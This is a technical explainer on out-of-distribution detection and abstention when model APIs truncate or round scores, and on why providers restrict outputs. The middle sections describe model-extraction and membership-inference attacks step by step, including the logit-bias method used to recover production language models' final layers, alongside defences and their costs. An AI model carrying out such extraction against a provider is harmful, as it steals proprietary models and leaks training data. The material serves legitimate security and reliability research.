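# Out-of-distribution detection and abstention when model outputs are truncated or rounded

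## Model outputs and the safety checks that read them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on, such as a photograph of an animal that is not among an image classifier's classes. Abstention is the related practice of withholding an answer when the model is likely to be wrong, often so that a person can decide instead. In both, software usually computes a number from the model's outputs and compares it with a threshold to decide whether to release the answer. The outputs are long lists of scores, but companies that sell access to models often return only the highest few, round them, or return none at all. A check designed for the full list must then work with less information or run where the full list is available.

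*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) traces the need for these checks to the closed-set assumption that every input belongs to one of the training classes. Real inputs often don't, and a classifier can give them misleadingly high confidence.

### From logits to a label

Suppose a classifier with four classes (cat, dog, fox, rabbit) is given a photograph of a cat. The network first turns the photograph into a list of internal numbers, called features. A final layer then combines the features into one raw score per class, called a logit, which can take any value. In this example, the logits are 4, 2, 1 and 0.

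The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides each result by the total:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponentials here are 54.6, 7.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which sum to 65.7, so the softmax probabilities are 0.831, 0.112, 0.041 and 0.015. The largest, 0.831, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which many systems use as a confidence score. The predicted label is cat, the class with this probability.

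Each step discards information. Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 3 from all four gives 1, −1, −2 and −3, which lowers every raw score but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Some OOD scores depend on that level, so probabilities alone are not enough to compute them. Keeping only the MSP discards how the other 0.169 splits among dog, fox and rabbit, which can matter. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) gives an example in which a digit classifier labels a picture of clothing as a 2. The picture looks fairly ordinary judged by the logit for 2 alone, and stands out only when the logits for 0 and 8 are also considered. Keeping only the label discards confidence, so "cat" at 0.831 and "cat" at 0.26 become the same output.

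Information can also be lost between the features and the logits, since four logits cannot carry hundreds of independent features. With many classes this bottleneck disappears. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) study ViT-B/16, an image model with 768 features and 1,000 classes, whose logits can hold all the information in the features. The loss there comes from reducing the logits to one number. For any given input, the MSP responds to small changes along a single direction in feature space and, to a first approximation, ignores the other 767. This result is local, because the direction varies with the input, and it doesn't by itself prove that the ignored directions hold anything useful. Some apparently do, since when Shin and Kim combined the MSP with a measure of how typical the features are of the predicted class, the combination ranked right answers above wrong ones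 at least as well as the MSP alone in 382 of 385 test conditions.

A language model repeats the same steps for each token (a word or part of a word) it generates. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), the network computes one logit for each token in its vocabulary, softmax converts the logits to probabilities, and the system samples the next token from those probabilities. Interfaces that expose scores usually return log-probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. For the cat photograph, these would be −0.19, −2.19, −3.19 and −4.19. The differences between them equal the differences between the logits, so taking logarithms loses no information that softmax kept.

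A 200-token answer from a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens involves 20 million scores. Each score measures only how likely a token is to come next, not how likely the answer is to be true. If two phrasings of the same correct fact are about equally likely, the first token of each gets a middling probability even though the fact is not in doubt.

### What the caller receives

The access level describes which parts of the model and its outputs the caller can see. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses a common three-way division. White-box access gives the caller the full weights, gray-box access gives some internal features, and black-box access gives output probabilities for each input, as with the commercial image service Clarifai. For output-based checks, finer distinctions within black-box access matter more, because "black-box" can mean that the caller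 receives a thousand probabilities or one word. The table uses the cat photograph as its example.

| Access level | What the caller sees | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 4, 2, 1, 0 | The features behind the scores |
| All probabilities, or their logarithms | 0.831, 0.112, 0.041, 0.015 | The overall level of the logits |
| Top-k probabilities, here with k = 2 | cat 0.831, dog 0.112 | How the remaining 0.057 splits, and between which classes |
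| Rounded, here the top 2 to one decimal | cat 0.8, dog 0.1 | The difference between, say, 0.76 and 0.84 |
| Label only | cat | All measure of confidence |

The order is a little artificial, because a provider can round a full vector as easily as a truncated one, and a rule that reads only the top score works better with two precise values than with a thousand coarse ones. Top-k scores also come in two forms, which *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) treats separately. With normalised log-probabilities, the caller can subtract the sum of the visible probabilities from one to get the total hidden probability. With raw top-k logits, the caller can't calculate that total and knows only that no hidden logit exceeds a certain ceiling.

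Many callers have the access described in the table's bottom row. Chauvin and colleagues tested OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 language models, and found that 23% of the reachable endpoints returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each position.

### Three families of check

An OOD check tests whether an input is unfamiliar by computing an OOD score and flagging the input if the score falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) sorts 21 such detectors into four groups by what they read. The first group uses only the logits, and its standard baseline is the MSP. The other groups adjust the network's internal activations or weights before computing a score, measure how far the features lie from those of the training data, or combine features with logits. A caller who sees only the model's outputs is therefore limited to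 the first group, even before those outputs are truncated or rounded.

In selective prediction, a system decides whether to trust a model's answer. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model f paired with a selector g. The selector equals 1 when a confidence score s(x) is at least a threshold τ, and the system then outputs f(x); otherwise it abstains. Sending the abstained cases to a person or another system is called deferral. For example, a content-moderation system in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) uses the larger of the probabilities for "hate" and "non-hate" as its confidence score and sends any post scoring below 0.965 to human review.

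Breast-cancer screening is a higher-stakes case. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed having software handle the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and refer the rest to a radiologist. The PRAIM study, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, examined a related approach in routine German practice, with more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Its software labelled scans normal or suspicious when its confidence was high, and gave no prediction for the others.

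Selective prediction depends on how the scores rank the answers rather than on their exact values. If every right answer scores 0.4 and every wrong one 0.3, the scores are poor estimates of accuracy, but a threshold of 0.35 separates the two perfectly. Luo and colleagues also point out that scores matching the true chance of being right can still leave wrong answers above the threshold.

The remaining family, ensemble disagreement, compares several models on one input. A deep ensemble averages the softmax probabilities of several networks, but the average can hide disagreement between them. Suppose two networks classify a handwritten digit. The average is 0.5 for "1" and 0.5 for "7" if both networks give those probabilities, but also if one network puts everything on "1" and the other puts everything on "7". *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes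 mutual information as the usual way to tell these cases apart. Mutual information is the entropy (spread) of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of each network's own probabilities. It is 0 when both networks split evenly and 0.69 when they contradict each other. Computing it requires every member's probabilities. A cruder check can count how many members chose each label, which works even with label-only access.

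The members can be language-model agents instead of classifiers. *DiscoUQ* (2026) takes a group of agents answering the same question and uses features of their disagreement to estimate whether the answer is reliable.

### Measuring a check

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose three familiar inputs have MSPs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones have 0.7 and 0.5. The familiar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. A tied pair counts as half, so the ties created by rounding tend to pull a high AUROC back towards 50%. In one test of DiscoUQ, the AUROC was only a little better than chance, rising from 57% with three agents to 64% with five.

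AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a deployed check uses only one. The false-positive rate at 95% detection fixes the threshold, but papers use the name for two different quantities. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so the rate measures false alarms. If the threshold catches 190 of 200 unfamiliar inputs and also flags 300 of 1,000 familiar ones, the rate is 30%. Rozumnyi and colleagues, like the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), treat familiar inputs as the positive class, so the rate, usually written FPR@95, measures misses. If the threshold accepts 950 of the 1,000 familiar inputs and 120 of the 200 unfamiliar ones, the rate is 60%. Lower is better in both cases, but the two rates are not comparable.

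The two basic measures of selective prediction are coverage, the share of cases the model answers itself, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If a model answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 40 wrong, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 5%. If it would have made 100 errors on all 1,000 cases, deferring the other 200 avoided 60 errors. Raising the threshold for answering usually lowers both measures, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve.

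### Unfamiliar, ambiguous and confidently wrong

A low score can mean that an input is ambiguous or that it is unfamiliar, and some failures produce no low score. For a network that reads handwritten digits, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) gives the examples of a shape halfway between a 1 and a 7, which is familiar but ambiguous, and a picture of clothing, which is unfamiliar and has no correct digit label. The network makes a confident mistake if it labels a neatly written 7 as "1" with probability 0.99, even though the input is familiar and a person would read it easily.

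Softmax scores handle ambiguity best, because a network can learn to divide its probability between overlapping classes. However, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) found correlations of only 0.24 to 0.55 between vision models' uncertainty and disagreement among human annotators.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect. Mukhoti and colleagues found that the softmax entropy for the same unfamiliar input could range from low to high across networks trained on the same data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem is inherent. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs, so it can confidently label an airplane that shares some of those features. Across 14 image models, logit-based scores had an average FPR@95 of over 60%. The scores also wrongly marked ordinary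 photographs containing several objects as suspicious, and separated them from truly unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

According to Li and colleagues, the argument also applies to ensembles, because their members converge as familiar training data accumulates, whether or not unfamiliar inputs exist. That seems right in principle, but the scores can still be useful. In Mukhoti and colleagues' tests, plain softmax entropy distinguished everyday objects from photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 94%, and a five-network ensemble reached 98%. Detection depends heavily on how close the unfamiliar input is to the known classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a test with deliberately close inputs, using 655 photographs that ImageNet had wrongly assigned to one of its 1,000 classes, including a Denison barb, a small fish, labeled "electric ray". No combination of model and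 detector brought the FPR@95 below 51%.

A confidence threshold cannot catch mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) studied wrong answers to factual questions that language models could answer correctly when asked another way, and found that the models gave 9% to 43% of these wrong answers with high certainty. Using an OOD detector does not reliably help, since Shin and Kim report that feature-based detectors are worse than plain MSP at spotting a classifier's own errors.

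One response is to handle the two questions separately. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) give each input an OOD score and a confidence score, each with its own threshold, and accept the answer only if both pass. The gains were clear for inputs very unlike the training data and marginal for unfamiliar inputs that resemble it. They also measure risk more strictly, counting every accepted unfamiliar input as an error. If 100 unfamiliar inputs are added to the earlier example and 30 are accepted, coverage of the familiar cases is still 80%, but selective risk rises from 5% to 70/830, or 8.4%. A second score can also require a second set of model outputs.

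### The conflict over scores

The scores these checks use also help outsiders copy the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier work that used returned log-probabilities to find a model's hidden dimension and recover one of its layers. Providers therefore have a reason to withhold scores that a check may need.

The first step in keeping a check working when outputs are truncated or rounded is to identify which outputs it uses. Truncation does not affect a rule based on the top probability, but a score that depends on the overall level of the logits cannot be computed if the interface returns only probabilities. The next step is to measure the loss in AUROC, false positives or selective risk on data similar to what the system will receive in use. Someone must then choose whether to run the check on the caller's side with restricted outputs, or inside the provider's system with the full outputs,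 releasing only a decision. An internal check loses no information, but people outside cannot observe it, so they need another way to verify it.

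## Why providers truncate and round outputs, and what that protects

Companies that sell access to a model return less than the full vector of scores mainly to hinder two kinds of attack. In model extraction, outsiders use the scores to copy the model or recover facts about its design. In membership inference, they use the scores to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Most restrictions that researchers have tested make these attacks slower or less accurate but don't stop them. Returning only the label usually hinders attackers more than rounding or truncation does, but it rules out any check that needs a confidence score.

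### Solving for a model's weights

Suppose a yes/no classifier takes one number x and returns the probability of "yes", p = 1/(1 + exp(−(wx + β))). Since ln(p/(1 − p)) = wx + β, each returned probability gives an attacker one linear equation in w and β. If x = 0 returns 0.269, then β = −1. If x = 1 returns 0.731, then w + β = 1, so w = 2, and the attacker has an exact copy after two queries.

If the provider returns only labels, the same two queries give "no" and "yes", so the boundary lies between 0 and 1. The attacker can keep halving that interval to locate the boundary at 0.5. But a model with w = 20 and β = −10 has the same boundary, so the attacker can't recover the confidence scores from any number of labels.

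Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, applied this idea to real prediction services. A logistic regression with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so d + 1 queries are enough to copy it. Their test models needed 41 on average. They also trained a ten-class digit classifier on Amazon's service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The copy agreed with the original on every input they tested.

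Copying a model took many more queries once the probabilities were removed. Two-class linear models took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as before. Multiclass models took about 26,000, 100 times as many as before, and the copies matched more than 99.9% of the original's answers. At Amazon's price at the time, a hundredth of a cent per prediction, 26,000 queries would have cost $2.60.

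Rounding gave less protection. For multiclass models, rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on the attack. Rounding to two or three places weakened it, but it still produced much better copies than an attack using only labels. In the example above, rounding to one decimal place turns 0.269 and 0.731 into 0.3 and 0.7, which gives w ≈ 1.7 instead of 2, and queries at other points would reduce the error. Decision trees were more sensitive to rounding because the attack used each confidence score to identify the branch an input had followed. Rounding to three or four places gave many branches the same score and severely weakened the attack on most of the trees.

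Rounding can also look like a stronger defense than it is when the attack isn't adapted to it. In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a student project at MIT, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested very small neural networks against an attack that relies on output differences of about 10⁻¹¹. Rounding the output to steps of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ defeated the attack in all nine trials. They then changed the attack to take larger steps and count how many rounding levels the output crossed, and it recovered all six networks with one hidden layer at the same precision. When the output was rounded to steps of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, the changed attack failed on five of the six. Rounding to that precision would hardly affect an OOD threshold, but in a preliminary run the attack succeeded on a network with two hidden layers even with much coarser rounding, so it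 isn't clear what precision would be safe.

### Training a copy on the answers

Large networks have too many weights to solve for in this way. An attacker can instead send a set of images, collect the outputs and train a substitute to reproduce them. *ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai et al., 2024) compares defences against this attack on four image classifiers. It uses up to 50,000 natural images as queries and assumes that the attacker knows the network's architecture. The table gives the accuracy of the best copy that any of the tested attacks produced.

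| Classifier | Original | No defence | One decimal | Label only | ModelGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (256 object classes) | 85.7% | 83.0% | 81.8% | 75.8% | 75.2% |
| CUB200 (200 bird species) | 82.2% | 71.3% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 75.1% | 66.0% | 64.8% | 61.2% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 93.7% | 87.9% | 87.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |

Rounding to one decimal turns every probability below 0.05 into zero, including most of those in a 256-class model, yet it lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy by 0.5 to 5 percentage points. Returning only the label lowered accuracy by 18 points for the bird classifier but by less than 2 for CIFAR-10, where labels alone are enough to train a good copy.

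The version of ModelGuard shown here groups similar outputs and gives them all the same answer. For each predicted label, the provider keeps an ordered list of the probability vectors it has already returned. If a new output is within a set distance of a vector on the list, the caller receives the first such vector instead of the true one. Otherwise, the provider returns the true vector and adds it to the list. Because the list is ordered, a repeated query always gets the same answer, so an attacker learns nothing by repeating it. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, which can't exceed 2, and the table uses a limit of 1.

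Tang and colleagues also measured how this affects honest users who rely on the MSP to detect unfamiliar inputs. The AUROC was at least 80% at limits up to 0.75, and in most cases above 70% at limits up to 1.5. Label-only answers always gave an AUROC of 50%, because every input gets the same score. A provider could therefore protect its model from copying about as well as with label-only answers and still give callers a usable, if mediocre, OOD score.

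Other defences in the comparison changed the probabilities without grouping them and did badly against an attacker who knew the method. Such an attacker can generate many plausible true probability vectors, apply the defence to each, and average those that produce the output received. One defence, also by Tang and colleagues, cut the accuracy of a simple copy of the Caltech256 model from 83% to 56%, but this averaging raised it back to 81%. Grouping protects better because many different vectors produce the same output, so averaging them recovers only the middle of the group.

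### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference matters most when belonging to the training set is sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was included reveals their diagnosis. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) built the attack by training "shadow" models that imitate the target. They knew which records each shadow model was trained on, so they could train a classifier to distinguish outputs on those records from outputs on new ones. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, and the attack exploits this difference.

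"Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models" tested several restrictions on two 100-class models, one trained on shopping records and one on Texas hospital stays. Random guesses about whether a record was in the training data would be right half the time.

| What the caller receives | Attack accuracy, shopping | Attack accuracy, hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | 92% | 83% |
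| Top 3 probabilities | 92% | 83% |
| All, rounded to three digits | 92% | 83% |
| Top probability only | 89% | 82% |
| All, rounded to one digit | 89% | 81% |
| Label only | 66% | 73% |

Truncation barely helps against this attack because most of the useful information is in the top probability. This is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), so a provider that returns it for OOD and abstention checks also gives an attacker nearly everything the attack requires.

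*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker who can send more queries overcomes much of the protection suggested by the drop to 66% and 73%. The paper's baseline attack guesses that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. Its accuracy is one half plus half the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data. On the same two datasets, this baseline scored 67% and 74%, which suggests that the earlier label-only attack exploited little beyond this gap.

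Their own attack alters the record slightly many times and counts how often the label stays the same. A record that keeps its label under heavy alteration lies far from the boundary between classes, and in a simple linear model that distance carries the same information as the confidence score. With 10,000 queries per record, the attack reached 87% on the shopping data, against 86% for an attack that used the probabilities, and 80% on the hospital data, against 84%. In their tests, MemGuard, a defence that alters the probabilities but never the label, reduced the probability-based attack to 50% and had no effect on theirs.

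Both papers used models that heavily overfitted small training sets, mostly of 10,000 records or fewer. Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that every attack weakened as the training set grew, so these figures would probably be lower for a model trained on far more data.

Changing how the provider trains the model did reduce the leak. Shokri and colleagues penalised large weights, which discourages a model from memorising its data. A moderate penalty cut the attack's accuracy on the shopping model from 92% to 77% and raised the model's accuracy from 66% to 72%. A penalty strong enough to bring the attack on the hospital model down to 52% also cut that model's accuracy from 55% to 35%. Choquette-Choo and colleagues concluded that only strong penalties of this kind, or differentially private training, which limits how far any one record can influence the model, meaningfully reduced the leak.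 Both usually reduce the model's accuracy, but neither requires the provider to hide scores.

### Recovering the last layer of a language model

A language model's final layer turns a few thousand features into perhaps 100,000 logits, one per token. The number of features is the hidden dimension, and each logit is a fixed weighted sum of the features. Suppose a tiny model has two features, a and b, and four tokens whose logits are a, b, 2a + b and a − b. Anyone who knows these relations and sees that the first two logits are 3 and 1 can work out that the others are 7 and 2. Similarly, every logit vector from a model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 is a combination of the same 4,096 basic vectors. An attacker can collect outputs until each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent outputs is then the hidden dimension. Probabilities have the same structure, because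 softmax removes only the overall level of the logits.

Commercial interfaces returned log-probabilities for only the top few tokens, but many also let callers add a number, called a logit bias, to chosen tokens' logits to encourage or block certain words. Together, these features were enough to reconstruct the full logit vector. If the interface shows five tokens, the attacker gives four tokens a large bias, which pushes them into the top five beside the model's usual first choice. The attacker then subtracts the first choice's log-probability and the bias from each of the four log-probabilities to get the differences between the original logits. Recovering one complete output this way takes 25,000 requests for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

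In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method, with permission, on five OpenAI models. For under $20, they recovered the final layers of two older models, ada and babbage, except for an unknown square matrix multiplying each layer, which can't be removed using the outputs alone. The hidden dimensions of these models were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden dimensions of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed and asked them not to publish. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated a hidden dimension of about 4,096 for gpt-3.5-turbo. Their measurements pointed to a value between 4,600 and 4,650, but they attributed the excess to corrupted outputs, so the estimate is partly a guess.

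How much harm this does is debatable. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper ones. Finlayson and colleagues thought providers might reasonably leave the access in place, because customers can use the pattern of possible outputs as a signature to detect unannounced changes to a model.

OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues told them about the attack. According to *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (Boyle, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2026), the major models no longer accept the specific queries that made it possible. Many interfaces return no log-probabilities at all, which complicates abstention, as discussed in a later section.

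Removing the logit bias seems to be a better way to stop this attack than removing log-probabilities. An attacker who can still set the bias can adjust it until a different token comes out on top, and so find the logits without seeing any scores. Carlini and colleagues needed 3.7 requests per logit this way, compared with 0.25 when they could see the top five log-probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no method for recovering full outputs without the logit bias, even with some log-probabilities still visible. Carlini and colleagues warned that other settings, such as an unrestricted temperature, might leak the same information. Still, a provider that removed the logit bias and kept the top few log-probabilities would block the known attack and preserve callers' confidence scores, though customers could no longer use the bias to control what the model writes.

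Carlini and colleagues also proposed milder restrictions, such as replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens, refusing requests that ask for both a bias and log-probabilities, and limiting the number of biased requests per prompt. They also suggested watching for suspicious query patterns, and splitting the final layer in two with a nonlinear step in between, so that the outputs are no longer linear combinations of a few thousand vectors. Only two of their proposals add noise. A provider can add it directly to the logits, or can add extra columns to the final layer and feed them small random numbers, so that the model appears wider than it is. With the extra columns, they made a GPT-2 model with 768 features appear to have 1,024.

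### Noise and its cost to honest users

Fresh random noise is a weak defence, because an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly and average the answers. Boyle and colleagues found in their tests that about 40 repeats were enough to undermine it. They instead compute the noise from the model's last hidden state and a secret key, so the same prompt always gets the same noise and repeating it doesn't help the attacker. The idea comes from text watermarking, in which a provider uses a secret key to nudge a model towards certain tokens and can later recognise the text as its own.

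On Mistral-7B, an open model that scores 57.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, adding the noise directly to the logits concealed the hidden dimension but lowered the score to between 44.8% and 55.3%, depending on the settings. A second method multiplies the logits by a scale factor, passes them through the softplus function, ln(1 + eˣ), which mostly preserves the order of the top tokens, and then adds noise to a quarter of the resulting values. With normally distributed noise, this method resisted every attack tested, and the model scored 56.6% and generated text about as fluent as before. With constant noise, the method failed because an attack designed against it estimated the hidden dimension at about 3,600, close to the true 4,096.

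The second method harms callers who use the probabilities more than exam scores suggest. On average, it moved half of the probability to different tokens, compared with 14% for the gentlest version of the simpler method. Its scale factor also varies at random between 1 and 4 from prompt to prompt. For the logits 4, 2, 1 and 0 from the cat photograph, before any noise is added, a factor of 1 gives a top probability of 0.80 and a factor of 4 gives more than 0.999. Two equally uncertain answers could therefore land on opposite sides of an abstention threshold. This would not show up in multiple-choice accuracy, which depends mainly on which answer ranks first. A caller who needs confidence scores might do better with the simpler method, even though its gentlest version lowers the exam score by 2.5 points.

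The table lists the restrictions and defences by the threat they address.

| Restriction | Threat it hinders | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 4–5 decimals | Solving for the weights of a multiclass linear model | None, in tests by Tramèr and colleagues; 2–3 decimals weakened the attack |
| Label only | Solving for the weights of a linear model | 50 to 100 times as many queries |
| Rounding to one decimal | Training a copy of an image classifier | Best copy lost 0.5 to 5 points of accuracy, according to Tang and colleagues |
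| Label only | Training a copy of an image classifier | Best copy lost 2 to 18 points; OOD detection by MSP fell to chance |
| Grouped outputs (ModelGuard) | Training a copy of an image classifier | Best copy lost 2.5 to 16 points; OOD detection by MSP got worse but still worked |
| Top 3 probabilities, or three digits | Membership inference | None, in tests by Shokri and colleagues |
| Top probability only, or one digit | Membership inference | Attack accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points |
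| Label only | Membership inference | Attack accuracy fell by 10 to 26 points, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues regained most of the loss with 10,000 queries per record |
| No log-probabilities, logit bias kept | Recovering a language model's last layer | About 15 times as many requests per logit, from figures by Carlini and colleagues |
| No logit bias | Recovering a language model's last layer | No known attack in 2024, according to Finlayson and colleagues |
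| Keyed noise after softplus | Finding a language model's hidden dimension | Resisted every attack that Boyle and colleagues tried; exam score fell by 1.2 points and half of the probability moved |

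## Which outputs each out-of-distribution score needs

A caller can use an out-of-distribution score only if the interface returns the outputs needed to compute it. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs only the highest class probability. GEN and LogitGap, two scores designed for models with many classes, need only the outputs for the more likely classes. Energy and maximum logit need raw logits, which can't be recovered from probabilities, and Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores normally need the network's internal features. In most published comparisons, the best probability-based scores do about as well as the logit-based ones, so a caller loses little by having probabilities instead of logits. With only labels, the caller loses most of the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs.

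In the formulas below, K is the number of classes, z₁ to z_K are the logits from highest to lowest, and p₁ to p_K are the matching softmax probabilities.

### MSP and maximum logit

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is p₁. A network that has learned a class well tends to give it most of the probability, so a low MSP suggests an unfamiliar input. The MSP can still be computed from truncated outputs, and rounding affects it only by creating ties between inputs.

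The maximum logit is z₁, the same idea without the softmax step. It needs only the top raw logit.

### Energy and the level of the logits

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that combines all the logits:

E = −ln Σ exp(z_i)

Large logits make the sum large and the energy very negative. Familiar inputs tend to produce larger top logits than unfamiliar ones, so the detector flags an input whose energy is above a threshold. The general formula also divides the logits by a temperature T and multiplies the result by T, but the comparison with softmax uses T = 1.

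Energy and the MSP are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula for the top class gives

ln p₁ = ln [exp(z₁) / Σ exp(z_i)] = z₁ − ln Σ exp(z_i) = z₁ + E

So the logarithm of the MSP is the maximum logit plus the energy. For a familiar input, z₁ is usually higher and E lower, so much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs cancels in the sum. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave a familiar photograph an MSP of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

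Softmax loses this difference because it ignores any constant c added to all the logits. The factor exp(c) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

exp(z_i + c) / Σ exp(z_j + c) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Energy falls by exactly c. The table compares two inputs whose logits differ by 5 in every class.

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 4, 2 | 5, −1, −3 |
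| Probabilities | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 | 0.997, 0.002, 0.0003 |
| Maximum logit | 10 | 5 |
| Energy | −10.003 | −5.003 |

A rule that uses only probabilities can't separate A and B, even at full precision, because their probabilities are identical. A caller can recover the energy from just the top logit and its probability, since rearranging the identity gives E = ln p₁ − z₁. For input A, that is −0.003 − 10 = −10.003.

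It isn't obvious that the overall level of the logits should indicate whether an input is familiar. The usual training loss is the negative log probability of the correct class, which depends on the logits only through softmax, so adding 5 to every logit for a training image would leave the loss unchanged. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of familiar inputs because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum in the energy formula. That is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee higher energy for inputs that weren't in the training data.

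The evidence that energy outperforms the MSP is mixed. In their tests on a CIFAR-10 network with six sets of unfamiliar images, energy cut the average FPR@95, the rate of missed unfamiliar inputs, from the MSP's 51% to 33%. The average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and it fell on two of the six sets. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) instead reports a higher average FPR@95 for energy (48%) than for the MSP (37%) on a ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs.

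### Entropy, GEN and LogitGap

Unlike the MSP, entropy takes into account how the remaining probability splits among the other classes:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Suppose a model with 1,000 classes gives its top class a probability of 0.5. If one other class has the remaining half, the entropy is 0.69. If the other 999 classes share it equally, the entropy is 4.15. Computing the exact entropy therefore requires all the probabilities.

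The extra information often makes little difference. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) found that entropy did not significantly beat the MSP on networks trained in the usual way, which put most of the probability on one class. Entropy was clearly better on networks trained with a different loss that produces more spread-out probabilities.

GEN, or generalised entropy, gives unlikely classes much more weight. Liu, Lochman and Zach (2023), in *GEN*, introduced the score, which adds up a power of p(1 − p) over the M most likely classes:

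G = Σ p_i^γ (1 − p_i)^γ, for i = 1 to M

DEEL's software guide *Generalized Entropy* lists 0.1 as the recommended value of γ. At this value, a class with probability 0.5 adds 0.87 to the score and a class with probability 0.0001 adds 0.40. In ordinary entropy, the same classes add 0.35 and 0.0009. GEN can therefore pick up patterns among unlikely classes that an overconfident MSP hides. But a model with 1,000 classes has hundreds of very unlikely ones, and small random changes in their probabilities could outweigh the rest of the score. Including only the M most likely classes makes the score less sensitive to these changes.

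A caller can compute GEN exactly from the top M probabilities, but rounding them may do more damage than truncation. A probability of 0.0004 adds 0.46 to the score, but adds nothing once it is rounded to three decimals. *GEN* reports that, across six image classifiers on ImageNet, the score improved average AUROC by at least 3.5% over competing scores that also need no retraining.

LogitGap, which Liang and colleagues proposed, is the difference between the top logit and the average of the next N − 1:

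LogitGap = z₁ − (z₂ + … + z_N) / (N − 1)

The motivation for this score came from measurements on CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption and can classify images by comparing them with one caption per class. For ImageNet photographs, the top logit averaged 30.8 and the others 17.3, a gap of 13.5. For unfamiliar photographs of species from the iNaturalist website, the averages were 26.5 and 17.9, a gap of 8.6.

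LogitGap doesn't keep the overall level of the logits, although Liang and colleagues present it as a way to keep information that softmax discards. Subtracting one logit from another cancels any constant added to both, so inputs A and B above both have a LogitGap of 7. Log-probabilities have the same differences as logits, so a caller can compute LogitGap from the top N log-probabilities alone.

An example in the LogitGap paper confirms this. The logits (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50) both give an MSP of 0.70, which the paper presents as evidence that softmax hides useful differences. But their LogitGap values are 1.540 and 1.543, so LogitGap hardly separates them either. The maximum logit does separate them. LogitGap gives every kept class equal weight, whereas the sum in the MSP's denominator depends mostly on the few highest logits.

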